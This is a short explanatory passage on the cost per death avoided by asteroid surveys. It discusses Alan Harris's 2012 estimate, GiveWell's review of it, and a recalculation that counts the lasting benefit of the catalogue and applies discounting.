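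The estimate made it possible to calculate the cost per death avoided. GiveWell quotes a report of a 2012 talk by Alan Harris, whose calculation was the basis for the figure of 91. In the talk, he put the toll at 64 deaths a year and expected 16 more years of searching, costing about $1 billion, to lower it to 33. He estimated that this would come to about $2 million per death avoided, which he called expensive as insurance, and thought the surveys' real value was scientific.

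Harris's figure appears to divide the yearly cost, about $62 million, by the 31 deaths avoided each year, which leaves out the lasting benefit of the catalogue. If the reduction in deaths continues for 100 years after the search ends, the cost is about $320,000 per death avoided, or $1.3 million with a 3 percent discount rate. Even Harris's figure is well below the $9 million that American regulators used at the time, although slightly above the 2003 team's worldwide value.

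Harris could question his own field's funding because he had a number that might turn out to be too small to justify it. GiveWell's reviewers could also list open questions, including how quickly astronomers would find the last large asteroids and how reliable the death estimates were. Astronomers have since answered much of the first question by continuing to search.
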